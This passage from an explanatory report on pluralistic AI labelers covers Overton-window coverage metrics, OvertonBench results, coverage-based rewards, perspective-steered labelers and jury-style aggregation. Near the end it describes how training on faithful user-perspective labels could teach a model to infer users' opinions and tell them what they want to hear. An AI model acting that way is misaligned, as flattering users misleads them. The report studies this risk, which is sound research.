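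Neither measure is enough alone. A has a validity of 1 because the single view it presents is reasonable, so a labeler that checked only validity couldn't tell it from C. A fourth response might set out both sides and add that doctors invented the debate to sell drugs. Its coverage would be 1, but its validity would be only two-thirds. A labeler that rewarded only coverage would rate it as highly as C and encourage the policy to mention as many views as possible. Both measures equal 1 only when the response presents the whole window and nothing else, which is the condition Sorensen and colleagues set.

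Weighted coverage counts each view by the share of people who hold it. A then scores 0.7, B scores 0.3, and C still scores 1. When no candidate resembles C, plain coverage would rate A and B equally, but weighted coverage would push the policy toward the majority view.

Under either version, the labeler prefers C to A even though 70% of this hypothetical population prefers A. The developer has decided that a good answer to a contested question sets out several views, and uses the population only to find out what those views are. That is a defensible policy for a general assistant, but it isn't a neutral summary of people's preferences.

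### Drawing the window

To draw a window from public opinion, researchers first ask people for their views in their own words. They then group people who hold similar views and either set a minimum share of support or have someone vet the resulting list. Suppose a survey on assisted dying produces these groups:

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Legal for terminally ill patients only | 52% |
| Legal for anyone with incurable, unbearable suffering | 18% |
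| Illegal, because deliberate killing is always wrong | 22% |
| Illegal, because disabled people would come under pressure to die | 8% |

With a 5% threshold, all four views are in the window. Raising the threshold to 10% removes the argument about disabled people, which changes how a labeler should score two otherwise good responses.

| Response | Coverage at 5% | Validity at 5% | Coverage at 10% | Validity at 10% |
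|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the first three views | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Presents all four views | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Labelers would prefer the fuller response with a 5% cutoff but the shorter one with a 10% cutoff. A policy trained on the labels from the 10% cutoff would learn to leave out an argument that one person in twelve finds decisive.

The survey doesn't show which threshold is right, and small samples make either one unreliable. If 60 people answer, a view that 8% of the population holds has a 13% chance of falling below a 5% threshold and a 35% chance of reaching a 10% one. Which views are included also depends on how the researcher groups them. Merging the two arguments against legalization would produce a single view with 30% support, enough to pass either threshold. But a response could then cover the opponents without mentioning disabled people.

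Vetting can correct some of these errors. Since Sorensen and colleagues' definition counts evidence as well as popularity, vetters could admit a well-argued view with 3% support. They could also keep out a popular view that a despised group deserves worse medical care. But that view would meet the definition if enough people held it, so the vetters would be applying their own moral standard. Critics of the Overton target object that this lets a few people decide what everyone else may consider reasonable.

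A public threshold partly answers that objection because anyone can see the rule and propose another. Vetters who depart from it can publish the views they removed and their reasons. Someone still has to judge which views to include, but a labeler without an explicit window makes the same judgment where others can't see it. Relatedly, Wu and Bodhwani require that people supply or validate the views in the window. Otherwise, a response could look diverse while presenting positions that nobody in the relevant population supports.

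The window also depends on which population researchers survey. A view that is rare in one country may be common in another, and a national window may omit a position common within a religious minority. Wu and Bodhwani found only four works on Overton pluralism that met their criteria for a clear objective and a human reference. All four treated the population as a whole rather than comparing countries or subgroups.

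### How much of the window models cover

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few attempts to measure coverage with human participants. Its benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 on politics and 45 on subjects such as religion, family and work. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three questions, so each question had about 60 respondents.

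Participants wrote a short statement of their own view, then rated responses from eight models on how well each represented it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people by these votes, assuming that people who agree with the same statements share a viewpoint. A response covers a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating of that response is at least 4.

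The table gives the results adjusted for question difficulty, along with three reference points. In the pooled figure, a view counts as covered if any of the eight models covers it.

| | Coverage | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Highest model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| Average of eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Lowest model (Gemma 3 27B) | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| All eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |
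| Covering one view per question | 0.169 | |
| Covering only the largest group | | 0.524 |

The typical response left out more than half of the viewpoints, and nearly a third of the viewpoints appeared in none of the eight models' responses. Seven of the eight models scored worse on the weighted measure than a response that satisfied only the largest group on each question.

The scores are hard to interpret, however, because OvertonBench sets no minimum support for a viewpoint to count. On a question about gay conversion, the procedure identified 13 viewpoints. The published figures imply that 61 people answered, with 50 of them in two groups and the other eleven each in a group of their own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only the two large groups, so it scored 2 out of 13, or 0.15. If a viewpoint had needed support from 5% of respondents to count, the model would have covered all of them.

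The voting data also suggest that the procedure sometimes divided one broad view into several. Participants approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group, but also 49% of those from other groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that some groups may differ only in nuance.

The average weighted score is still only 0.48, so tiny groups can't be the whole explanation. The coverage rule probably accounts for some of the rest. If nine people in a group of ten give a response a 4 and one gives it a 3, the average is 3.9 and the response fails, even though nearly everyone feels mostly represented. Responses may fail large groups this way more often, because people who share a position don't always agree on whether a text expresses it. The benchmark provides good evidence that models omit views people hold, but a score of 0.4 doesn't mean a model omits 60% of the views most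 people would call reasonable.

The ranking of models also changed with the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on political questions and the lowest weighted coverage on the others, while DeepSeek V3 did roughly the reverse. A coverage test built from political questions is therefore not a reliable way to choose a labeler for moral ones.

### Coverage and political neutrality

The 15 political questions come from Model Slant, a dataset in which people compared pairs of responses for political slant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues could therefore check whether the models people judged most neutral also covered the most views. If anything, the more neutral models covered fewer views. The correlation across seven models was −0.41, and o4-mini, the second most slanted model in Model Slant, had the highest coverage. Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, since chance would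 produce a correlation this strong more than a third of the time.

However, a response can be neutral without covering the range of reasonable views, or the reverse. A response that calls assisted dying a complex and deeply personal matter favors neither side, but it gives neither side's reasons. One that covers the case for legalization, the case for a narrower law and the religious objection may still seem to a reader to lean toward legalization.

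Reducing political slant may therefore not increase coverage. Meta said it wanted Llama 4 to articulate both sides of contentious issues, and reported that the model showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. Yet Llama 3.3 scored slightly higher than Llama 4 Maverick on both sets of questions in OvertonBench, with and without weighting. The differences are too small to show that Meta's changes reduced coverage, but there is no sign that the changes increased it either.

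### Whether an AI labeler can judge coverage

Few developers can run a survey every time they change a model, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether an AI labeler could predict the human ratings on the political questions. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written statement and that person's ratings of other responses to the same question, then asked it to predict how that person would rate a new one. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 error from averaging the person's other seven ratings.

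For the paper's headline result, the researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with predicted ones and ranked all eight models again. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the original. But the other seven models kept their human ratings in each test, which makes close agreement much easier to achieve. Ranking all eight models by the published predicted scores gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the labeler ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation is 0.68.

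The predicted scores may still be good enough to discard weak candidates early, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose. The labeler's top four models included three of the four that people ranked highest, compared with two for a random choice. Its errors would be more serious in training, because a policy trained on a labeler's scores can learn to produce whatever the labeler overrates.

The test was also easier than the job many labelers would have. Gemini had a statement from each person, so it didn't need to discover the views itself. On a new question with no survey, a labeler would have to identify the reasonable views from its own knowledge. If that knowledge didn't include the argument about pressure on disabled people, the labeler would give full marks to a response that covered only the other three views.

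The researchers checked whether the prediction errors differed between groups and found no significant difference by sex or ethnicity, and a small one by political party. This is mildly reassuring, but all those people had already told the labeler what they thought. The straightforward way to address the objection about unfamiliar views is to collect views from people first and give them to the labeler as a checklist. The labeler then only has to judge whether each view appears in the response, which is much easier.

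### Turning coverage into a reward

A checklist also allows training directly on coverage. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to write responses that match lists of reference perspectives. They started from ValuePrism, a dataset of social situations paired with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. They removed near-duplicate perspectives and had a language model add new ones until every situation had at least five.

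During training, the policy writes a list of perspectives followed by a summary for the reader. A small model that measures similarity of meaning then compares every listed perspective with every reference. Two perspectives count as a match only if each is the other's closest counterpart and their similarity passes a threshold. This one-to-one rule stops a single vague sentence from earning credit for several views. The reward for a response $a$ is

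$$R(a) = \alpha_{cov}\,r_{cov}(a) + \alpha_{uniq}\,r_{uniq}(a) + R_{fmt}(a)$$

where $r_{cov}$ is the share of reference perspectives with a match, $r_{uniq}$ is the share of the listed perspectives that are distinct from one another, and $R_{fmt}$ rewards the required layout. Coverage can contribute up to 1.5 points, uniqueness up to 0.3 and layout up to 0.2.

The table compares the results with those of models that were explicitly told to give several perspectives. The first column shows how strongly the responses imply the reference perspectives, on a scale of 0 to 100. The second column shows scores from an adapted version of OvertonBench, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Modular Pluralism is an earlier system that combines the output of several models, each trained on a different community's texts.

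| Model | Match with references | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, instructed | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on coverage | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly worked, even though the trained model received no instruction to be pluralistic. It beat GPT-5.4 on situations like those in its training data but fell slightly behind on OvertonBench, so part of its advantage probably comes from learning what perspectives in this dataset look like. Its gain over the instructed version of the same model carried over to OvertonBench, but an AI labeler measured that gain, and the previous results give some reason for caution about such measurements.

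The experiments also bear on the complaint that Overton-style answers are too long. Without the uniqueness reward, Fu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model covered about as many perspectives, but its responses kept getting longer during training. The extra text was mostly repetition, which gave the model more chances to match a reference. With the reward, response length stabilized without an explicit limit. The summary also matched the references better as training progressed, while staying about the same length.

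An answer can cover the range of reasonable views without being very long, but only if the number of views is manageable. Few readers want 13 separate positions on one question. A developer can shorten the list by raising the threshold for including a view or by merging similar views, though either loses distinctions that some people care about. It may be better for a short answer to cover a few broad positions well than to name every variant.

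The reward has no term for validity. Suppose one response lists only the five reference perspectives, and another lists those five plus five distinct ones that match none of the references. Both have full coverage and full uniqueness, so they earn the same reward. Penalizing every unmatched perspective would be risky with this dataset, because the reference list might be missing a reasonable view. A validity term would make more sense if people had drawn and checked the window, and it would discourage the policy from adding fringe positions just to be safe.

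### False balance

A response can have perfect coverage and validity and still mislead readers. If it gives each of the four views on assisted dying a paragraph, a reader may conclude that they have similar support, although one has 52% and another 8%. This is the usual charge of false balance, and weighted coverage doesn't answer it because the weights affect only the penalty for omitting a view, not the prominence of the views included.

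The simplest reply is to state how much support each view has. A response could report that about half of people favor legalization for terminally ill patients only, and that 8% oppose legalization mainly because of the pressure it could put on disabled people. A labeler could check those figures against the survey and mark down a response that omitted them or got them wrong. This would require the shares that the Overton target was supposed to do without, so someone would again have to name a population and keep the numbers up to date. But the shares would inform readers instead of determining which view they see.

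Stating how many people hold a view can also mislead readers, because popularity is poor evidence on a moral question. Some readers will dismiss the argument about disabled people when they learn that only 8% of people share it, even if the argument is strong. The response should give the reasons for each view as well as its share. Where a view depends on a factual claim, such as what happened to disabled patients in places that legalized assisted dying, the response should also describe the evidence. If the evidence has settled a factual claim, the response shouldn't present it as one view among others, however many people reject it.

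Even with these additions, critics could disagree about whether a response is balanced. One might want space divided according to how much support each view has, and another according to the strength of its arguments. The objection is weaker than it appears, because frequency matching would usually show a reader only one of the views.

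## Labeling from a specified perspective

A response that covers every reasonable view suits a reader who wants an overview. It is less useful to a hospice that wants a model to answer within its religious teaching, or to a researcher who wants to know how opponents of assisted dying would judge a new response. Both need a labeler with the steerable target. Such a labeler prefers response A when judging as a supporter of assisted dying, and the even-handed response C when judging as an opponent.

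Developers can specify the perspective in at least five ways. The table shows what each might look like for one opponent of assisted dying.

| What goes in | Example | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic description | "A 70-year-old Catholic woman" | A verdict the model associates with such people | The verdict reflects a stereotype |
| Value profile | "Believes deliberate killing is always wrong; dislikes vague answers" | A verdict that fits the text | The text misstates why she judges as she does |
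| Principles | "Prefer responses that protect vulnerable people" | A verdict that applies the list | The principles conflict and the list doesn't rank them |
| Past judgments | Eight of her earlier choices between responses | A prediction of her next choice | A few choices reveal little about unusual views |
| Attribute weights | High for sanctity of life, low for personal liberty | A combined score and a winner | Qualities missing from the list count for nothing |

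Each label also has to be recorded with its perspective, or the perspective becomes hidden context of the kind that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied.

### Movement and fidelity

A labeler that changes its verdicts when given a perspective may only be reacting to a word in the prompt. Wu and Bodhwani propose checking whether the change brings its labels closer to those of the people the perspective names:

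$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

Here $P_0$ is the distribution of the labeler's verdicts when it is given no perspective, $P_{s=g}$ is the distribution when it judges as a member of group $g$, and $P_H^g$ is the distribution of the group's own verdicts. $D$ is a measure of distance, such as total variation. A positive $\Delta_g$ means steering helped.

Suppose a labeler given no perspective prefers A to C 60% of the time, while 45% of regular churchgoers prefer A. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.15. The table shows what could happen when the developer asks the labeler to judge as a regular churchgoer.

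| Steered share for A | Distance from churchgoers | $\Delta_g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 35% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.35 | −0.20 |

In the last row, steering moved the labels in the right direction but much too far. They show a divided group as almost unanimously rejecting A, and they are less accurate than the unsteered labels. The labels in the middle row pass the test but still exaggerate the group's opposition by ten points. A developer should therefore check whether the steered labels fall above or below the human figure, as well as whether $\Delta_g$ is positive.

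Wu and Bodhwani also recommend including questions on which groups barely differ. A faithful labeler's answers should hardly change on those questions, whereas a labeler that relies on stereotypes may invent a difference. The result should also hold when the description is reworded, and steering shouldn't damage unrelated abilities.

If the perspective belongs to one person, the developer can compare how often the labeler correctly predicts that person's verdicts with and without the added information. When a principle or professional role has no population to match, people who understand the principle or do the job have to check whether the labeler applies it properly.

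### Demographic descriptions

Demographic descriptions are easy to write, but language models learn from text that rarely identifies its author's background. Much of the text that mentions blind people, for example, may come from sighted writers. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether models therefore portray a group as outsiders imagine it.

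They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, while others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answered as people with the same identities. The researchers compared the models' text with both sets of human answers, using six measures of similarity.

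One question was what it is like to have a given identity in American society. Across four models and six measures, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. In an answer about immigration, GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

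The models also flattened groups, giving less varied answers than the groups' members did on every question and by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five answer categories. Making GPT-4's output more random didn't solve the problem, because the text became incoherent before it became as varied as the human answers.

These results apply only partly to labelers. On annotation tasks such as judging whether a message was toxic, the researchers found no tendency to imitate outsiders, because identities made little difference to human or model answers. Flattening is more of a concern. If 45% of churchgoers prefer A and the labeler chooses C in every run, its labels leave out the preference of nearly half the group. Asking what percentage of churchgoers would choose A might reduce this error, since stated percentages matched human shares better than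 repeated verdicts did in Ni and colleagues' experiments.

The researchers ran the models in 2023, so the size of these effects may have changed. They expect the problem to persist as long as models learn mainly by predicting online text that isn't linked to its authors' identities. This is plausible, but only tests on newer labelers can confirm it.

### Past judgments and value profiles

Even when a description doesn't trigger a stereotype, it may reveal little about how someone labels. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much different kinds of information help. They trained a model to predict people's ratings from one kind of information about the rater, and trained another with no such information. They then tested both on new raters. The usable information is the reduction in the average logarithmic penalty:

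$$I = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, g(R))$$

$Y$ is the rating, $X$ is the item, and $g(R)$ is what the model receives about rater $R$. The first term is the penalty without that information and the second is the penalty with it.

A person's past ratings were generally the most informative. Demographics usually added little, except in a survey of US political opinions, where political affiliation was a strong predictor. Written value profiles were usually more informative than demographics but less informative than past ratings. To create a profile, Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's ratings and described the values that could explain them. The profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings on all four large datasets.

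Only three of those four datasets cover individual people, and their topics are toxicity, hate speech and political opinions. The fourth treats each value, right or duty as if it were a rater. A dataset of chat preferences is closest to an AI labeler's work, but it was too small for confident comparisons.

The advantage of a profile is that people can read and edit it. To check that the text controlled the predictions, Sorensen and colleagues showed Gemini two profiles and two predicted distributions for the same item, and asked it to match them. Gemini matched them correctly 80% of the time on chat preferences and 90% to 96% of the time on the other datasets. This is good evidence that the predictions follow the words in the profile, but it doesn't show that the people described would recognize themselves in it.

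Many sets of values can explain the same ratings. Suppose someone repeatedly rejects arguments for assisted dying. She may believe that killing is always wrong, or she may worry that disabled people would be pressured to die. If the profile gives the wrong reason, it could still predict her choice between A and B, but it would mislead the labeler about a response that proposes strong protections for disabled people. Profiles can also expose convictions that people never agreed to reveal. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write their own profiles.

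A developer can also use a few shared profiles instead of one for each person. The researchers grouped people by which of several profiles best predicted their ratings. Two profiles kept 60% of the usable information about toxicity ratings and 51% of that about political opinions. The political groups closely matched ideology, but the toxicity groups mixed people from different demographics. For a toxicity labeler, "has a high tolerance for offensive language" may therefore be a more useful perspective than an age or nationality.

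### Simulating one rater

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested past judgments on actual comparisons of chatbot responses. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 judgments, with 21 people judging helpfulness and 21 judging harmlessness. Each person made 100 choices per task and could prefer either response or remain neutral. They then watched replays of their sessions and explained their choices aloud.

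The AI labeler received between one and eight judgments from a person and predicted 60 others. In some setups, it also received the person's explanations, a record of how they clicked through the task, or both. Combining these options with four models produced 64 setups.

| Method | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among three labels | 33.3% | 33.3% |
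| Average labeler with no personal information | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Average of the 64 personalized setups | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained judgments | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The last setup beat the same model without personal information by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. But the researchers chose it from 64 setups using the same judgments on which they report its accuracy, so those gains are probably somewhat overstated. Explanations generally helped. Click records were cheaper to collect but tended to reduce accuracy.

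Some of the improvement came from personal information. When the labeler received another annotator's judgments instead, its average accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. But the personalized labelers did not significantly beat a rule that always predicted a person's most common label, without using a language model or the responses themselves.

The results are least encouraging for minority positions. On items where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the labelers predicted that annotator's label about 36% of the time. That is slightly better than random guessing, which would get a third of them right, though He and colleagues point out that a labeler that follows the majority would get none right. Annotators who disagreed with others more often were also harder to predict, with correlations between disagreement and accuracy of −0.46 on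 harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness.

The study didn't ask annotators to repeat their judgments later, so some errors may reflect annotators being inconsistent. Newer models might also do better than the ones tested, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For now, a developer shouldn't assume that a labeler can use a few of an unusual rater's past choices to label as that rater would.

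### Principles and attribute weights

A developer who wants a labeler to follow a policy, rather than imitate a person, can write down principles, but those principles can conflict. For example, a policy that calls for both balance and a clear answer doesn't settle whether C's balance matters more than A's clarity.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated how AI labelers see a response's qualities from how much weight they give those qualities. In the study, 21 labelers chose the better response in 50,013 pairs and compared each pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. The table shows how often two labelers agreed.

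| Response pairs | Agreement on the winner | Agreement on single attributes |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,013 | 74.0% | 88.2% |
| 11,524 that divided the labelers | 49.8% | 84.3% |

The researchers chose the second set so that at least a third of the labelers who gave a definite verdict backed the less popular response, which guarantees low agreement on the winner. If all 21 choose a side, 53% of labeler pairs agree in a 14–7 split and 48% in an 11–10 split. But agreement on attributes fell by only about four points, so labelers can see much the same qualities in two responses and still choose different winners.

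When two labelers chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which response was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time about the correctness of the final answer and 64.2% about which response was more factually accurate. Some disputes over winners are therefore partly disputes over facts, and a developer shouldn't settle the factual disputes by changing the labeler's priorities.

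Where priorities do cause the disagreement, attribute weights give the developer direct control. Cao and colleagues model the probability that a labeler chooses the first response as

$$P(\text{first wins}) \approx \sigma(b + \mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{d})$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}$ records which response has more of each attribute, $\mathbf{w}$ contains the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose an attribute counts as 1 if A has more of it and −1 if C does, and that A is more decisive and C is more balanced. If a reader gives decisiveness a weight of 1.5 and balance a weight of 0.5, the total is 1 when $b$ is zero, and A wins with a probability of 73%. If an editor swaps the weights but the labeler's description of the two responses stays the same, the total is −1 and A's probability falls to 27%.

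A developer can set the weights by hand or estimate them from examples labeled according to the desired standard. Cao and colleagues estimated them for 17 datasets and raised average agreement with the datasets' own labels from 66.48% to 71.97%. All 21 labelers improved. Estimating the weights worked better than fine-tuning for all four models tested when they used 256 examples from each dataset, but fine-tuning was better for three of the models when they used all the training data, perhaps because it can learn trade-offs that change from one prompt to the next.

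To test principles against weights, they also listed the six attributes with the largest weights as criteria in a prompt and compared the results with those from a weighted sum of the same six.

| Labeler | Unchanged | Six criteria in the prompt | Six weighted attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 68.58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 70.94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 73.26% |
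| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 70.69% |

Both methods helped every labeler. The weights had an advantage because the training labels determined how much each attribute counted, whereas labelers given the prompt had to decide this themselves. Principles that state an order of priority might reduce this advantage.

The study mostly concerns general standards of quality, so it doesn't show that weights can represent a moral minority. Weights can't express anything missing from the attribute list. If responses A and B are equally clear, detailed and polite, no weights on those qualities will distinguish a supporter of assisted dying from an opponent. The list would need an attribute for the values or position that each response defends.

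### Choosing the response nearest a target

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, used moral attributes of this kind. Their method, few-shot comparative regression, gives a model the definition of an attribute and five similar examples with scores. The model then explains and scores all the candidate responses together. After it has scored every attribute, a program picks the response whose scores are nearest the target:

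$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sqrt{\sum_k (s_{rk}-t_k)^2}$$

Here $s_{rk}$ is response $r$'s score on attribute $k$, and $t_k$ is the perspective's target score for that attribute. Suppose A scores 0.2 on sanctity and 0.9 on liberty, while B scores 0.9 and 0.2. For an opponent whose target is 1.0 on sanctity and 0.3 on liberty, B is closer, at a distance of 0.14 compared with 1.0 for A. For a supporter whose target is 0.2 and 1.0, A is closer by a similar margin. The developer can store the scores and apply a new perspective without running the model again.

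A positive weight always rewards more of an attribute, while a target can specify a moderate amount. A target would suit someone who wants a response to mention religious objections without making them the whole argument.

The researchers tested the method on moral questions scored for six values, including care, liberty and authority, and on HelpSteer2, scored for five qualities such as correctness and length. The table shows how often each method picked the response that human annotations placed nearest the target. Guessing would be right half the time on HelpSteer2.

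| Dataset | Model | Target described in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions | Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Comparative regression did better in every case, but moral questions remained difficult even for the larger model. Describing the target in the prompt worked especially badly when the target was a low score on every attribute, because the models tended to choose high-scoring responses. Letting a program make the final choice reduced this bias.

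The targets were combinations of numbers that Adams and colleagues generated, not profiles of real people. The experiment therefore tests whether a labeler can follow a profile, but not whether the profile represents anyone. To test that, a developer would have to compare the labels with those of the people the profile is meant to represent.

### Similar accuracy with different reasons

The specified perspective can also be an organization's. A company may want a labeler to apply the company's policy, including its unwritten habits. Weller and Barkett (2026) examined in *Whose Alignment?* whether models that match an organization's decisions also weigh the facts of a case as the organization does.

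They estimated one set of weights from an organization's past decisions and another from each model's decisions on the same cases. They compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the weights have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. One test used 1,000 fair-trial decisions by the European Court of Human Rights. The other used historical German consumer credit decisions, with equal numbers of good and bad risks in the main comparison.

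On the credit cases, five models had similar accuracy, between 44% and 54%, but rated very different shares of applicants as good risks. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% as good risks and was right 52.5% of the time, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good risks and was right 48.3% of the time. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference, which matters a great deal to applicants. However, all five models did about as well as chance, and at that level models with very different policies can easily have similar accuracy.

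In the court cases the pattern was reversed, and models whose weights were closer to the court's were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.85. Accuracy can therefore be a reasonable guide to a labeler's priorities in one setting but not in another.

Some models that started far from the court's weights moved much closer when the prompt described those weights. GPT-5.4-nano's similarity rose by 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.68. The same method produced only small improvements on the credit cases. The researchers also showed models how their decisions differed from the organization's. Grok 4.1 Fast had rated 37.5% of applicants as good risks. After being told that this was too few, it rated 99.5% as good risks, well above the 70% in the historical data, which is the kind of overshoot a fidelity test should catch.

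### The case for naming a perspective

A labeler that isn't given a perspective still weights some criteria above others. Cao and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness. A developer who specifies a perspective replaces such defaults with an assumption that others can inspect and dispute.

An audit has to examine the labels as well as the stated reasons. In the credit study, Claude Haiku 4.5 called foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the weights estimated from its decisions showed much less reliance on it. A profile or list of principles shows only what the developer asked for, so the fidelity test is still needed to find out what the labeler did.

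Specifying a perspective also lets labelers judge a minority view by the standards of people who hold it. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two arguments against assisted dying is better. If the whole population voted, 70% of the judgments would come from supporters of assisted dying, who might choose the argument they find least objectionable. A labeler taking an opponent's perspective would choose the argument that best expresses the opponent's view. Those labels could help train a model to present the minority's case well, which neither frequency matching nor a simple coverage score is designed to do.

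This advantage depends on the labeler knowing the perspective well enough. The results for individual raters suggest that the labeler may know unusual perspectives least well, so developers should collect more evidence about minority positions than about familiar ones.

### Choosing and refusing perspectives

Someone has to choose the perspective, and the choice can determine the labels. A hospital could ask for labels that reflect the judgment of its doctors, its patients or the religious order that founded it. Each could be legitimate, and even a perfect fidelity score would not show which one the hospital should use. A developer can at least publish the choice and test how many labels would change under a different one.

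A labeler should also refuse to adopt some perspectives. The historical credit policy gave weight to applicants' sex, marital status and foreign-worker status, so a labeler that applied it faithfully could reproduce discrimination. When Weller and Barkett described the policy to the models, the models moved closer to its weights on legitimate information, such as loan length, but not to its weights on sex and marital status or foreign-worker status. This may have been a desirable refusal, but the researchers couldn't tell it apart from a failure to apply the policy.

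It would be safer for developers to set such limits openly than to rely on a labeler's unexplained resistance. They could exclude protected characteristics from an attribute list, or reject a profile that calls for giving a despised group worse medical care. People will dispute where those limits belong, just as they dispute which views belong in an Overton window.

A further objection applies when the perspective belongs to the user who will read the answer. If a supporter of assisted dying likes responses that agree with her, a faithful labeler will reward those responses. A model trained on those labels could learn to infer users' opinions and repeat them. A more faithful labeler would make this worse, because it would better predict what each user wants to hear.

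The objection is weaker when the perspective concerns how a model should answer, because a supporter of one side may still prefer to read both. Developers can ask users what kind of answer they want and judge factual accuracy by the same standard for every user. They still have to decide what to do about users who say they want agreement.

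## Combining many perspectives into one training signal

A hospital that can't choose between the perspectives of its doctors, its patients and its religious founders could ask for labels from all three. Each response would then have three judgments, but ordinary training needs a single score. Someone has to pick a rule for combining the judgments or design the training to keep them separate. That decision can change which response training favors, even if every labeler represents its perspective faithfully.

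### Filling the seats of a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets a practitioner decide whose judgments count. The practitioner specifies a jury's make-up, such as six women and six men. The system draws matching annotators at random from a dataset, predicts how each would label a new item, and combines the predicted labels by majority vote for a yes/no question or by averaging for a score. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median result, along with how often other juries of the same make-up would have decided differently.

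The label depends on how the jurors' votes are combined as well as on who the jurors are. Suppose a jury on assisted dying has seven supporters and three opponents. The supporters vote for response A, which argues for legalization, and the opponents vote for the even-handed response C. A majority vote selects A, the same result as an ordinary majority label. Averaging the votes gives A a score of 0.70.

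The researchers tested the system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. When the ratings were reduced to toxic or not, the raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. The system's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. Eighteen online moderators composed juries with 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors found in the original dataset, which changed 14% of the classifications. This is good evidence that composition matters in practice, but it doesn't show that the moderators' juries gave better verdicts. Taking the median also protects only against errors about a few jurors. If the model misjudges most jurors in the same way, every simulated jury will have the same error.

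A jury's make-up can also depend on the item. In one of the paper's scenarios, four of the twelve seats go to members of whichever group a news article concerns. A developer could similarly reserve seats for disabled people on questions about assisted dying, on the grounds that the law would affect them most. The labels would no longer match the population, but the reason would be clear. Gordon and colleagues also compute the smallest change in a jury's make-up that would reverse its verdict, which would show how much the verdict depends on the reserved seats.

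### Weights, and what happens when a perspective splits

With steered labelers, weights take the place of seats. If perspective $a$ has weight $w_a$, the combined label for a prompt and its two responses $q$ is

$$P(z \mid q) = \sum_a w_a\, P_L(z \mid q, a), \qquad \sum_a w_a = 1$$

Wu and Bodhwani give the equivalent formula for human populations. If each group's weight is its share of the population and every labeler is accurate, the mixture reproduces the population's judgments.

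If a developer who doesn't know the shares weights every perspective equally, the label depends on how many profiles the developer writes for each side. The table shows the effect of replacing one profile of an opponent with two, one for people who think deliberate killing is always wrong (22% of the population) and one for people who fear pressure on disabled patients (8%).

| Perspectives | A's share, equal weights | A's share, population weights |
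|---|---|---|
| Supporters; opponents | 50% | 70% |
| Supporters; opponents of killing; opponents worried about pressure | 33% | 70% |

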